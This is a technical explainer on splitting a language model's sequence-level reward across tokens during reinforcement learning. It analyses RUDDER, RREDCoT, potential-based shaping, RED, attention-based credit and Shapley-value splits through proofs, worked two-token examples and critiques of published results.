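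An optimal redistribution can also go out of date. Suppose the model writes C after A only 20% of the time. A is then worth 0.36, less than B, and the update rightly favours B. If the model later learns to write C, A becomes worth 1, but rewards computed for the old policy would still favour B. RUDDER keeps updating its redistribution during training. The RUDDER paper also suggests estimating the expected later reward and moving it forward to the current step, which would correct a suboptimal redistribution.

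Using the reward-to-go fixes all of these examples because their token rewards are prefix-only. This follows from the baseline argument for dropping earlier rewards; return equivalence alone is not enough. For example, the earlier rule that assigns the whole reward to the first token satisfies RUDDER's theorem, but training with it stalls even under reward-to-go.

#### Discounting

If a learner discounts rewards by a factor $\gamma$ per step, moving a reward to a different token changes its discounted value, which can change which policy is best. Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.99 and two responses of 100 tokens have rewards of 1 and 0.5. If a rule puts the 1 on the last token and the 0.5 on the first, the discounted returns are about 0.37 and 0.5, so the worse response has the higher return.

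When rewards are discounted, the redistribution has to preserve their discounted sum. *Exploiting the Flexibility of LLM Inference for Frequency Regulation Service* (2026), which applies redistribution to a power-grid problem, divides each sequence into segments and proves that every policy keeps its value if the redistribution preserves the discounted sum within each segment. Language-model training often sets the discount factor $\gamma$ to 1, in which case the undiscounted theorem is enough for the objective.

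Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic POMDPs to Challenge Memory-Augmented RL*, prove return equivalence for agents that see only part of the state, and note that delaying a reward by $k$ steps under discounting requires dividing it by $\gamma^k$. Their experiments show that two return-equivalent problems can differ in difficulty for the same algorithm. In one task, PPO agents performed worse as the delay grew, although the optimal policy stayed the same. In a pole-balancing task, performance did not decline steadily with delay.

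#### Learned value functions

*What Makes a Social Agent's Interactions Effective?* (2026) combines redistribution with PPO to train a language model on conversations that receive one reward at the end. Each turn also earns the change in a score that is zero at the start and end of the conversation, so the total reward stays the same. PPO then uses these rewards with a learned value function and the advantage formula of Schulman and colleagues.

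At $\lambda = 1$ that formula is safe for prefix-only rewards. At smaller $\lambda$, the value network's errors affect the update, and the split affects those errors. In the extreme case where $\lambda = 0$ and an untrained network outputs zero everywhere, each token's advantage equals its own reward, so the split in the table above would teach the model to write B.

Holzleitner, Gruber and colleagues (2020) prove in *Convergence Proof for Actor-Critic Methods Applied to PPO and RUDDER* that versions of PPO and RUDDER converge to a local minimum of their loss functions, even with deep networks. The proof assumes smooth functions, separate weights for the two networks, and suitable learning rates. It doesn't cover PPO's clipped objective, because its version of PPO limits policy changes with a smooth penalty instead.

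Holzleitner and colleagues say that the result "does not imply convergence to an optimal policy". In RUDDER's case, this is because the loss trains the estimated action values to match the immediate redistributed rewards. If all the reward comes at the end, the estimates for A and B both converge to zero, which gives no reason to choose A.

### RREDCoT: redistribution for reasoning traces

*RREDCoT* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2026) applies RUDDER to the long chains of reasoning that language models write before an answer. The target is the optimal redistribution, which here gives each part of the reasoning a reward equal to the change in value it causes. It estimates this change without a separate LSTM and, unlike VinePPO, without sampling continuations.

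It first cuts the reasoning into segments, since evaluating every token would take thousands of calculations per response. It splits the text at generic markers such as line breaks, then repeatedly merges the neighbouring segments with the lowest combined entropy until it reaches a chosen number of segments, at most 120 in one of the training runs. Entropy here measures how uncertain the model was about its next tokens, so the remaining boundaries tend to fall where the model could plausibly have continued in different ways.

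The method then relies on a reference answer $y^*$ and a worked reference solution $u^*$ from the training data. After each segment, it computes the probability that the model would give to each of them if it had to write them next. The raw coefficient of a segment is the change in these two probabilities:

$$\sigma_t^{\text{raw}} = \big[p(y^* \mid h_{t+1}) - p(y^* \mid h_t)\big] + \big[p(u^* \mid h_{t+1}) - p(u^* \mid h_t)\big],$$

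where $h_t$ is now the prefix before segment $t$. The first difference measures how much closer the model is to answering correctly at once, and the second stands in for the value of reasoning further.

#### The bias of the estimate

The estimate of future value counts only the reference solutions and omits every other successful continuation, so when rewards are non-negative it can be too low but never too high. Taking differences does not always remove this error. For example, if a segment lowers the probability of the reference solution from 0.3 to 0.1 but raises the probability of another correct solution from 0.2 to 0.6, the true value rises from 0.5 to 0.7 while the estimate falls from 0.3 to 0.1.

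Ielanskyi and colleagues acknowledge that the differences could be "nonsensical" when a problem has several dissimilar solutions. They consider this rare, partly because mathematics problems usually have a unique answer. But a unique answer can have many derivations, and the estimate depends on the probability of particular ones. In their correlation study, the estimates do agree fairly well with sampled values, especially late in the reasoning.

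#### Are the coefficients redistributed rewards?

After normalizing the coefficients, RREDCoT uses them in the update

$$\sum_{t} \sigma_t\, A(y)\, g_t,$$

where $A(y)$ is whatever multiplier the underlying algorithm gives the whole response, such as GRPO's advantage. Ielanskyi and colleagues state that $\sigma$ must sum to 1 to satisfy return equivalence, and that under this condition RUDDER's theorem ensures the same optimal policy.

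The theorem would apply if $\sigma_t R$ were a reward given at step $t$ and the learner maximized the total. If that learner used the full return in every update, the result would be equivalent to broadcasting. RREDCoT instead multiplies each $g_t` by only its own coefficient. This matches RUDDER's method of using only the immediate reward, which is justified when the redistribution is optimal. Coefficients that sum to 1 do not guarantee an optimal redistribution. For example, coefficients of 0 for the first token and 1 for the second sum to 1, but with them the model never learns to choose A. The coefficients in RREDCoT are therefore token weights, and the theorem does not show that they leave the objective's gradient unbiased. Nor does it support the paper's claim that Dr. GRPO, a GRPO variant that divides by a fixed length, changes the optimal policy.

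Lafuente-Mercado uses weights of the same form and makes them sum to 1 for a more modest reason, to keep the size of the update comparable across weighting schemes.

In RREDCoT's main training run, the coefficients need not even sum to 1. The run used L1 normalization, which divides each coefficient by the sum of their absolute values. If any segment lowers the estimated value, its coefficient is negative and the sum is below 1. The signs can then cause trouble, even with perfect value estimates. The next table applies the formula to the two-token example under the uniform policy, with the reward minus 0.55 as the advantage:

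| Response | Advantage | Changes in value | $\sigma$ after L1 normalization | Multipliers on $g_1$ and $g_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AC | 0.45 | 0.05, 0.40 | 0.11, 0.89 | 0.05, 0.40 |
| AD | −0.35 | 0.05, −0.40 | 0.11, −0.89 | −0.04, 0.31 |
| BC or BD | −0.05 | −0.05, 0 | −1, 0 | 0.05, 0 |

D is the mistake in AD, but its coefficient and the advantage are both negative, so their product is positive and the update makes D more likely. The same happens to B. The average update to the first token is −0.011, toward B, while the true gradient is 0.025, toward A. Using the plain reward instead of the advantage corrects the direction, but the average update is then 0.14, more than five times the true gradient.

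#### Training results

For the main comparison, Ielanskyi and colleagues trained a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters on mathematics problems for 500 steps, with responses of up to 25,000 tokens. They sampled eight responses to each test question and reported these average scores:

| Test | Before training | GRPO | RREDCoT |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 0.692 | 0.850 | 0.908 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.429 | 0.600 | 0.583 |
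| AIME 2026 | 0.267 | 0.442 | 0.475 |
| Minerva | 0.906 | 0.915 | 0.935 |
| MATH-500 | 0.781 | 0.804 | 0.823 |

RREDCoT scored higher on four of the five tests and lower on AIME 2025. An AIME test has 30 questions, so RREDCoT trailed by the equivalent of half a question on AIME 2025 and led by one question on AIME 2026. The results have no error bars, and differences this small could come from the randomness of a single training run.

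RREDCoT also used 1.5 to 2 times as much compute as GRPO, with no increase in peak memory. Both methods trained for 500 steps, so the comparison does not show which would do better with equal compute. GRPO could have run for roughly 750 to 1,000 steps with the compute RREDCoT used. The learning rate was 0.000001 for GRPO and half that for RREDCoT, which seems fair to GRPO because it did worse at the lower rate.

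A smaller experiment used the model's own answer in place of a reference solution. The researchers normalized the coefficients with a softmax, which makes each one positive and their sum exactly 1. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on responses of up to 1,024 tokens and compared it with published models that other researchers had trained with GRPO. RREDCoT scored higher on three of five tests, with its largest lead on AMC 2023 (0.800 against 0.725), and lower on AIME 2024 and Minerva. For each test, the researchers reported the better of two RREDCoT checkpoints and the best of three GRPO checkpoints, which inflates both sets of scores.

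## Token rewards as changes in a potential: the case that can be proved

RUDDER's theorem guarantees that a split keeps the same best policy, but not that training will find it. For text, an older theorem about bonuses provides most of that missing guarantee whenever a rule sets each token's reward without using later tokens. It implies that such a split has the same effect as subtracting a baseline.

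### The theorem and its proof

A potential $\Phi$ is a function that gives every state a number. Potential-based shaping adds

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

to the reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that a policy is optimal with this bonus if and only if it is optimal without it.

Klassen illustrates the remedy using the bicycle that circled its starting point. The potential rises by 3 with each step towards the goal, so each step away subtracts 3 from the reward and a full circle adds no net bonus.

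The proof adds up the bonuses over one episode. If the agent passes through states $s_1, \dots, s_{T+1}$, then

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \gamma^{t-1}\big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^{T}\,\Phi(s_{T+1}) - \Phi(s_1).$$

Each intermediate potential is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. The term $\Phi(s_1)$ is the same whatever the agent does. If the final potential is zero, the bonuses change the return of every episode from a given start by the same amount, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

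The cancellation also works from any later state onwards. As Klassen notes, shaping lowers the value of every action in state $s$ by $\Phi(s)$, whichever policy the agent follows. For a language model, all next tokens after a given prefix therefore lose the same amount of value, and the differences in value between them stay the same.

The argument requires a potential that depends only on the state and stays fixed, so that the amount added on entering a state matches the amount subtracted on leaving it. The bonus must also use the same discount that the learner applies to its rewards. A further requirement, which is easier to miss, concerns final states.

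### Where episodes end

Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example in which an agent chooses between two goals. One has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the other has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. With shaping, their returns are $1000\gamma$ and $100 + 10\gamma$, so the agent prefers the goal with zero reward whenever $\gamma$ is above about 0.1. This happens because the term $\gamma^T \Phi(s_{T+1})$ does not cancel and depends on where the episode ends.

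Grześ therefore sets the potential to zero in every state where an episode ends, even if it ends only because of a step limit. Omitting the bonus for the last step, as Grześ had earlier proposed, does not solve the problem, because the potentials one step before the end can differ in the same way.

Without discounting, all final states can share any constant potential, not only zero. If rewards are discounted, a non-zero constant $C$ adds $\gamma^T C$ to the return, which depends on the episode length $T$. For example, if $\gamma$ is 0.99 and $C$ is 1, a 100-step episode gains 0.37 and a 200-step episode gains 0.13, so the agent has a reason to finish early.

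In text generation, every complete response is a separate final state. If the potential comes from a neural network, its outputs for these states will almost certainly differ. The designer has to replace them with zero, including for responses that reach the length limit.

### In what sense the form is necessary

Conversely, Ng, Harada and Russell proved that any bonus of a different form changes the best policy in at least one task. Grześ explains that the proof picks transition probabilities to suit the bonus. Such a bonus may still leave the best policy unchanged in a particular task. For example, subtracting 0.4 for writing A could change the best policy in some tasks, but in the two-token example AC remains the best response.

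In text generation, the transitions are fixed because writing a token always appends it to the prefix. Any bonus that depends only on the prefix and the token is therefore a change in some potential. Let $\Phi(h)$ be the sum of the bonuses for the tokens written to reach prefix $h$. This sum is well defined because there is only one way to write a given prefix, whereas two routes to the same square in a maze might have different totals.

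For text, any bonus that depends only on the prefix can be written as $\Phi(h_{t+1}) - \Phi(h_t)$, so whether it can change which policy is optimal depends on the potential at the final states. The penalty of 0.4 for A gives AC and AD a final potential of −0.4, while BC and BD have 0.

Unequal final potentials change which response is best under some rewards but not others. Suppose the final potentials of two responses differ by $d$, the response with the lower potential has a reward higher by $d/2$, and all other responses have much lower rewards. The bonus then reverses the order of the top two. In the example, if AC's reward were 0.8 instead of 1, the charge would leave it with 0.4, less than the 0.5 for BC. Without discounting, a bonus therefore preserves the best response under every possible reward only if it adds the same total to every response to a prompt.

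### Changing potentials and starting values

*Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (Devlin and Kudenko, 2012) extends the theorem to potentials that change while the agent learns. The bonus must use the potential each state had when the agent arrived there. Suppose a rule adds 0.6 on reaching A but subtracts only 0.3 on leaving, because the potential was updated in between. Responses that start with A would keep an extra 0.3. A language-model trainer can avoid this by scoring each response with a single version of the potential.

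The potential may also depend on the step number, as in the online notes *Reward Shaping*, where the term added at step $t$ is $\gamma\,\Phi_{t+1}(s') - \Phi_t(s)$. For text, this adds no generality, because a prefix determines its length.

Wiewiora showed that shaping with a potential $\Phi$ has the same effect on learning as adding $\Phi$ to the initial value estimates. Suppose two learners store an estimated value for each action. One receives shaping bonuses, and the other receives none but starts with estimates that are higher by $\Phi(s)$ in every state $s$. If both see the same experiences, the potentials cancel in the error that drives each update, so both learners' estimates change by the same amount. They also choose actions with the same probabilities if their choices depend only on differences between the values in a state, as they do in most standard methods.

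A potential is therefore a set of initial guesses, and bad guesses can slow learning. Wiewiora points out that when initial values are too low, a learner may need time exponential in the number of states and actions just to find a goal. The theorem guarantees that the best policy stays the same, but it doesn't guarantee faster learning.

### The result for text

For any split whose token rewards are prefix-only and add up to $R$, let $\Phi(h_t)$ be the sum of the rewards for the tokens before token $t$, and let $\Phi$ be zero once the response is complete. Each of those rewards depends only on text already in $h_t$, so $\Phi$ is a function of the state.

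Under the original rewards, every token earns zero except the last, which earns $R$. Adding the change in $\Phi$ gives

$$0 + \Phi(h_{t+1}) - \Phi(h_t) = r_t \quad (t < T), \qquad R + 0 - \Phi(h_T) = R - \sum_{k<T} r_k = r_T.$$

These are the token rewards of the split, so every sum-preserving, prefix-only split is potential-based shaping of the original reward. If the token rewards add up to $R + c$, the same proof works with a final potential of $c$, which is allowed because $c$ is the same for all responses to the prompt.

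The proof fails for an equal split because the reward the split gives A depends on whether C or D follows, so no single number can be the value of $\Phi$ after A.

Without discounting, the reward-to-go from token $t$ is

$$\sum_{k=t}^{T} r_k = R + c - \sum_{k<t} r_k = R - b(h_t),$$

where $b(h_t)$ is the amount paid so far minus $c$. The prefix determines $b$, so it is a valid baseline, and the expected gradient is the same as when every token receives the full reward. The converse is also true. Any baseline that depends only on the prefix can be turned into a split by paying each token the change in the baseline and settling the difference at the end.

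This is stronger than return equivalence because it covers the update as well as the objective. It also means that, under reward-to-go with samples from the current policy, a prefix-only split cannot improve the direction of the average update and can only change how noisy the update is.

The two-token example shows both effects. The table gives the update to the choice between C and D at the uniform policy, averaged over all four responses, with separate parameters for each prefix:

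| Reward paid for A and for B | After A: mean | After A: variance | After B: mean | After B: variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 (everything at the end) | 0.1 | 0.055 | 0 | 0.031 |
| 0.6 and 0.5 (the values) | 0.1 | 0.010 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 and 1 | 0.1 | 0.055 | 0 | 0.031 |
| −1 and 2 | 0.1 | 0.330 | 0 | 0.281 |

The split that gives 0 for A and 1 for B trained the model to write B when each update used only the current token's reward. Under reward-to-go, the mean is correct in every row, so this split no longer has that effect, and its variance is exactly the same as when the reward is left at the end. Giving −1 for A and 2 for B is a much worse estimate of the values, and it makes the variance six times as large after A and nine times as large after B.

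None of these splits changes the update to the first token, because its reward-to-go is always the full $R$. Only the constant $c$ can change that update. Giving A and B rewards equal to their gains over the starting value makes $c$ equal to −0.55, which has the same effect as using the average reward as a baseline.

#### With a learned value function

PPO complicates this result because it usually sets $\lambda$ below 1, which lets errors in the value network affect the average update. Wiewiora's idea carries over, however. If $V'$ is the value network trained on the shaped rewards, the one-step error is

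$$\delta_t = r_t^{\text{original}} + \big[V' + \Phi\big](h_{t+1}) - \big[V' + \Phi\big](h_t).$$

This is the error that PPO would compute from the original rewards if its value network were $V' + \Phi$. For every $\lambda$, a split therefore affects PPO's advantages exactly as adding $\Phi$ to the value network would. Once $V'$ has learned the shaped values, it equals the original value minus $\Phi$, and the split no longer has any effect. Before that, a good potential makes PPO's advantage estimates more accurate, and a bad one makes them less accurate.

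### RED: differences in the reward model's score

*RED* uses a reward model that has already learned to score complete responses. The same network can produce a score after every token, so the method needs no extra training. If $S(h)$ is the score for text $h$, each token earns

$$r_t = S(h_{t+1}) - S(h_t).$$

For example, a user asks whether Walt Disney was the original creator of Mickey Mouse. The response begins with "Yes" and then restates the claim. The reward model gives the whole response 0.8. Ordinary training assigns all of it to the end token. RED assigns the largest share to "Yes" because that word raises the score most.

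The sum of these rewards is $R(y) - S(h_1)$, where $S(h_1)$ is the score of the prompt alone. The split is sum-preserving because $S(h_1)$ is the same for every response to the prompt. It is also prefix-only as long as the reward model scores each position using only the text up to that point, as models built from LLaMA or Qwen do.

RED therefore meets both conditions of the proof when there is no discounting. Its potential is $S$ on unfinished prefixes and zero at the end. RED can also weight its token rewards by $\beta_c$ and mix them with the original reward, which only scales the potential to $\beta_c S$.

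Under reward-to-go, "Yes" receives the same credit as in ordinary training, apart from the constant for the prompt, but the words that follow receive different credit. Suppose the score is 0 for the prompt and 0.7 after "Yes". The multiplier for "Yes" is the full reward of 0.8, and the multiplier for the next word is only 0.1, because the score has already reached 0.7.

#### Corrections to the paper's argument

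The token rewards in *RED* fit an ordinary Markov decision process, because the current prefix and the next token determine both scores and therefore the reward. The method doesn't need the wider framework it borrows from RUDDER. *RED* describes the rewards as non-Markovian on the grounds that they depend on the previous state or even on the complete sequence, but neither reason holds. If the rewards did depend on the complete sequence, the baseline argument would no longer apply to them.

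The paper's shaping proof shows that the advantage is unchanged if the values are exact, but it omits the condition on final states. Adding the change in $S$ to the original reward without setting $S$ to zero at the final state would give a total of $2R - S(h_1)$, which would double the reward relative to any KL penalty. RED avoids this problem because it replaces the original reward instead of adding to it.

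The discount is inconsistent as well. The paper's definitions require $\gamma$ to be below 1, while its token rewards are plain differences without the factor $\gamma$. With such a discount, a response of $T$ tokens would have the return

$$\gamma^{T-1} R - S(h_1) + (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=2}^{T} \gamma^{t-2} S(h_t).$$

The last term rewards the model for keeping the score high before the response is complete. For 100 tokens and $\gamma = 0.99$, the final score has a weight of 0.37 and the scores of the unfinished prefixes have a combined weight of 0.63, so the best policy could easily change. In the experiments $\gamma$ was 1, so this problem did not arise.

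#### Results against sparse rewards

The researchers compared RED with PPO and with RLOO, a REINFORCE method that samples several responses per prompt and subtracts the average reward of the others. They used question answering (the Nectar dataset) and summaries of Reddit posts (TL;DR), with LLaMA-7B, LLaMA3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B as starting models. The table shows the mean score from the reward model and GPT-4's verdict, given as the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses against the model before reinforcement learning:

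| Task | Model and method | Reward score: sparse | Reward score: RED | GPT-4 margin: sparse | GPT-4 margin: RED |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nectar | LLaMA, PPO | 1.455 | 3.475 | 2.0 | 39.0 |
| Nectar | LLaMA3, PPO | 3.965 | 5.625 | 12.5 | 13.0 |
| Nectar | Qwen2.5, PPO | 4.155 | 4.504 | 6.5 | 5.0 |
| Nectar | LLaMA, RLOO | −0.079 | 0.253 | 5.5 | 16.5 |
| TL;DR | LLaMA, PPO | 0.218 | 0.222 | 15.0 | 33.0 |
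| TL;DR | LLaMA3, PPO | 1.883 | 1.986 | 59.5 | 57.0 |
| TL;DR | Qwen2.5, PPO | 0.623 | 1.668 | 31.0 | 44.0 |
| TL;DR | LLaMA, RLOO | 0.202 | 0.205 | 12.5 | 7.5 |

RED raised the reward score in all eight comparisons, but it raised the margin in GPT-4's evaluations by more than 10 points in only four. Training maximizes the reward score, so GPT-4's evaluations are the more independent test.

GPT-4 also directly compared the outputs of PPO with and without RED. On Nectar, RED won 33% and lost 19.5% with LLaMA, and won 41% and lost 29% with LLaMA3. The margins were smaller on TL;DR, at 51.5% to 43.5% with LLaMA and 51.5% to 46% with LLaMA3. These percentages are all multiples of 0.5, which suggests about 200 comparisons each, few enough that chance could explain the differences on TL;DR. Twenty human participants, who answered ten questions for each dataset, also chose RED's output more often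 than PPO's, by 42% to 23.5% on Nectar and 46.5% to 36.5% on TL;DR.

A third task used separate reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness. With LLaMA, RED improved both scores under PPO. Under RLOO, the helpfulness score rose from 1.33 to 2.27, but the proportion of safe responses fell from 44% to 37%.

The RLOO results are hard to interpret. In its usual form, RLOO uses only the total reward of each response, as GRPO does, so RED should make no difference. Any effect must come from a version of RLOO that uses the token rewards separately, or from chance. On Nectar, RLOO with RED scored higher than RLOO alone on the test set but much lower on the training set (0.298 against 1.264).

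For PPO, the value-network identity suggests how RED might work. The experiments used $\lambda = 0.95$, so RED in effect added the reward model's running score to the value network's estimate. This would help if the network's estimates start near zero, but if the network starts as a copy of the reward model, as is common, the sum counts the same score twice. A reward model learns from complete responses, so its scores for unfinished text may predict the final score poorly. The proof would still hold, but the noise reduction depends on how accurate those predictions are.

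RED's training curves also show the model moving further from the reference model than under plain PPO. The higher scores may come partly from moving further in the same direction, which PPO might also have done with more steps or a higher learning rate.

#### Two further tests

*RED* credits some of its success to leaving out the prompt's score, which it compares to starting with optimistic or pessimistic values. To test this, the researchers added the score back, split equally among the response's tokens. The test score on Nectar fell from 3.475 to 2.772, still well above PPO's 1.455, while the training scores of the two versions were almost identical, at 3.345 and 3.339. But each token's share depends on the length of the finished response, so the new version is also no longer prefix-only, and the experiment cannot isolate the effect of the prompt's score.

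Another experiment added random noise to each token's reward, then adjusted the last token's reward to keep the total unchanged. RED still outperformed sparse rewards when the noise was as large as the natural variation in the token rewards. The paper presents this as evidence that an inaccurate split does little damage. But the noise averaged zero whatever the model wrote, so it could not bias the update. The experiment therefore did not test a split that consistently favours the wrong tokens.

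### Other potentials for text

*What Makes a Social Agent's Interactions Effective?* applies the same construction to whole turns of a conversation. After each turn, the trainer prompts the model for the plan it would record if the conversation stopped there, and a program checks that plan. A workable plan adds 0.25 to the potential, and a comparison with a parallel conversation can raise or lower it by 0.10. The trainer samples these plans from the current model, so the potential is random, but the baseline argument still holds because the plans don't depend on later turns. On 240 test tasks, the method succeeded 28.3% of the time, compared with 25% for PPO with the reward at the end, a difference of eight tasks.

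*Length Value Model* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposes using a prediction of the remaining length as a potential. The prediction ranges from −1, when much text remains, to 0 at the end. A direct length penalty favours shorter responses. Using the prediction as a potential rewards each step towards finishing, but it changes the total reward by the same amount for every response, so shorter responses gain no advantage. The paper correctly states the conditions for this, including a matching discount and a potential of zero at the end. It recommends freezing the potential during training, because the standard guarantee does not directly cover a potential that changes with the policy. Zhang and colleagues did not run any reinforcement learning with this potential.

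Bonuses outside this form can still be useful. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) had language models write reward functions for simulated tasks such as finding a key and opening a door. They state that the resulting bonuses aren't guaranteed to preserve the best policy, since the code doesn't enforce the potential-based form and may include penalties for standing still. A bonus for every step can encourage an agent to prolong an episode. The equivalent for text is a bonus for every token, which favours longer responses.

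Even a single bonus for picking up the key can change which behaviour is best. Without discounting, the bonus is potential-based only if the designer subtracts the same amount by the end of the episode.

Wang and colleagues had a language model write a reward function, then revise it using results from short training runs. In one door task, agents succeeded 2.3% of the time without bonuses and 97.6% with the revised function. On an easier task that involved avoiding lava, success fell from 64.4% without bonuses to 38.2% with the model's first function, and revision raised it only to 54.4%.

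## Splits computed from the finished response: attention, Shapley values and equal shares

The baseline argument covers any split that sets a token's reward before the model writes the next token. Many published splits require the finished response, usually because they measure a token's importance by its effect on the score of the complete text. Most of the papers that propose these splits still cite the potential theorem.

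Let $L_t = \sum_{k<t} r_k$ be the amount such a rule assigns to the tokens before token $t$. The reward-to-go is $R - L_t$, so the average update is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[g_t\,(R - L_t)\big] = \mathbb{E}[g_t R] - \mathbb{E}[g_t L_t].$$

The first term on the right is the correct gradient and the second is the error, which is zero for prefix-only splits. If the rule computes $L_t$ from the finished response, the amount of reward assigned to earlier tokens can differ between two candidates for token $t$, so the learner compares the candidates using the wrong numbers.

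### Attention-based credit

In a transformer, each position takes a weighted average of information from other positions, using attention weights that add up to 1. Chan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, use these weights to split the reward, a method they call attention-based credit (ABC). They average the weights over the parallel heads of the reward model's last attention layer and keep those that the final position gives to each token of the response. They then rescale these to weights $\alpha_1, \dots, \alpha_T$ that add up to 1, and token $t$ earns $\alpha_t R$. The reward model already computes the attention weights when it scores the response, so the split takes almost no extra computation.

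ABC comes in two versions. The first adds the attention shares to the original reward, so the total is $2R$. The second gives weight $\beta$ to the attention shares and $1-\beta$ to the original reward at the last token, so the total stays $R$.

#### Proposition 3.1, premise by premise

According to Proposition 3.1 of the paper, a policy that is optimal for the ABC reward is also optimal for the original one. The proof tries to write the attention shares as changes in the potential

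$$\Phi(s) = r_C \sum_{i \le I(s)} \alpha_i,$$

where $I(s)$ is the position of the last token written so far and $r_C$ is the reward of the completed response.

The potential theorem requires $\Phi$ to be a function of the state. Suppose the attention shares of the two tokens are 0.9 and 0.1 in the response AC, and 0.1 and 0.9 in AD. The formula then gives the state A a potential of 0.9 if C follows and 0.02 if D follows, so $\Phi$ is not a function of the state.

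Chan and colleagues partly anticipate this. They define $r_C$ as the reward of the completion that the current policy would produce from the state, which is a definite number if the policy always picks its most likely token. But then the subtraction in the proof fails. If the policy would write C after A, the potential of A is 0.9. Writing D instead leads to a finished response with potential 0.2, a change of −0.7, but ABC gives that step 0.18. The change in potential matches ABC's reward only for tokens that the policy would have written anyway, whereas a claim about optimality has to compare those tokens with the alternatives. Chan and colleagues also suggest taking expectations when the policy samples its tokens. This version does not even preserve the sums, because under the uniform policy A would receive 0.46 whatever follows, C would still receive 0.1 and D 0.18, and the attention rewards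 would total 0.56 for AC and 0.64 for AD.

The last premise is that the potential is the same constant in every final state. It fails because all the shares have been added by the end of a response, so the final potential is $R(y)$, which varies between responses. The damage is small. In the first version of ABC, it doubles every response's reward, which doesn't change the ranking of responses but halves the relative strength of any KL penalty.

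So the proof fails, although its conclusion is true when each token receives its share of the actual final reward. Every response's token rewards then sum to $R$, or every response's sum to $2R$, and by return equivalence the same policies remain optimal. Chan and colleagues infer that "there could be no downside in using ABC" if training converges on an optimal policy, but it may not.

#### A run that ends at the wrong response

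Take the mixed version with $\beta = 1$, so that attention decides the whole split:

| Response | Reward | Attention shares | Token rewards | Reward-to-go at token 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AC | 1 | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.1 |
| AD | 0.2 | 0.1, 0.9 | 0.02, 0.18 | 0.18 |
| BC or BD | 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25 |

The shares in each response still add up to its total reward. But after A, the second token's update compares 0.1 for C with 0.18 for D, even though C's total reward is 0.8 higher. Choosing C assigns 0.88 more to the first token, and reward-to-go excludes that share from the second token's update. Under the uniform policy, the average update to this choice is 0.01 toward D, while the true gradient is 0.1 toward C.

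The first token's reward-to-go is the full reward, so its update is correct given how the model currently chooses the next token. At first the update favours A, which is worth 0.6, over B, which is worth 0.5. As the model learns to write D, the value of A falls, and once D follows A more than 62.5% of the time, B is the better first token. From then on, both updates point the wrong way. With separate parameters for each prefix, training ends with the model writing B and earning 0.5.

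Changing $\lambda$ in PPO does not fix this. For any $\lambda$, the last token's advantage is its own reward minus the predicted value of its prefix, so D still beats C.

Mixing in the original reward helps. At the second token, C has a reward-to-go of $1 - 0.9\beta$ and D has $0.2 - 0.02\beta$, so the update favours C when $\beta$ is below about 0.91. The version of ABC that adds the shares to the original reward corresponds to $\beta = 0.5$, so it favours C in this example. No value of $\beta$ above zero guarantees that the update favours the token leading to the higher reward, because the threshold shrinks towards zero as the rewards get closer. If AD had a reward of 0.9 with the same attention shares, the update would favour D for any $\beta$ above about 0.12.

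Only measurement can show whether real attention weights behave like this. *SCAR* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which ABC assigns most of the credit to tokens near the end, including the final full stop, and almost none to earlier words. With attention like that, the split is nearly the same as leaving the reward at the end, so it does little harm and adds little information.

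### Equal shares when lengths vary

If all responses have the same length, an equal split, which gives each token $R/T$, only makes the updates for later tokens smaller. Real responses differ in length, and the model's own output determines the length because a response stops when the model generates the end token.

Suppose the model has written one token and can either stop at token 2 with a reward of 1 or continue to token 10 with a reward of 0.6. Stopping has a reward-to-go of $1/2 = 0.5$. Continuing collects nine shares of 0.06, for a total of 0.54. The update favours the longer and worse response because the reward-to-go excludes the first token's share, which is half the reward if the model stops but only a tenth if it continues.

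The bias grows with the length of the text already written. An end token at position 100 receives a hundredth of the reward. If the model instead continues to 200 tokens, the 101 tokens from position 100 onward together receive just over half of the longer response's reward. Continuing therefore looks better whenever the longer response's reward is more than about 2% of the shorter one's.

Negative rewards reverse the bias. If stopping at token 2 earns −1 and continuing to token 10 earns −0.6, the rewards-to-go at token 2 are −0.5 and −0.54, so the update favours stopping even though continuing earns the higher reward. A reward model's scores have no natural zero, and adding a constant to all of them changes nothing in ordinary training. Under an equal split, however, that constant can determine whether training produces long or short responses.

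### Shapley values

Attention shares have the same sign as the total reward, so ABC cannot penalize a bad word in a good response. Shapley values can. They come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among players. One imagines the players arriving in every possible order, records how much each raises the payoff on arrival, and averages over the orders. With $N$ players and a payoff $v(S)$ for each group $S$, player $i$ receives

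$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(N-|S|-1)!}{N!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

Shapley values add up to the payoff of the full group of players minus the payoff of the empty group. In text, the players are tokens or phrases, and the payoff $v(S)$ of a group $S$ is the reward model's score when everything outside $S$ is blanked out.

Suppose a reward model scores short film reviews for positive sentiment. It gives 0.3 to "not", 0.05 to "bad", 0.95 to "good", 1 to "not bad", 0.2 to "not good", and 0 to blank text. In "not bad", the word "bad" raises the score by 0.05 if it is added first and by 0.7 if it is added second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.375. "Not" receives the remaining 0.625. In "not good", the word "good" raises the score by 0.95 if it is added first and lowers it by 0.1 if it is added second, so it receives 0.425 and "not" receives −0.225.

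These are sensible explanations of the two scores, but as token rewards under reward-to-go they teach the model to write "good" after "not", because 0.425 is more than 0.375. If "not" replaces A, "bad" replaces C and "good" replaces D in the earlier example, the run again ends at B with a reward of 0.5.

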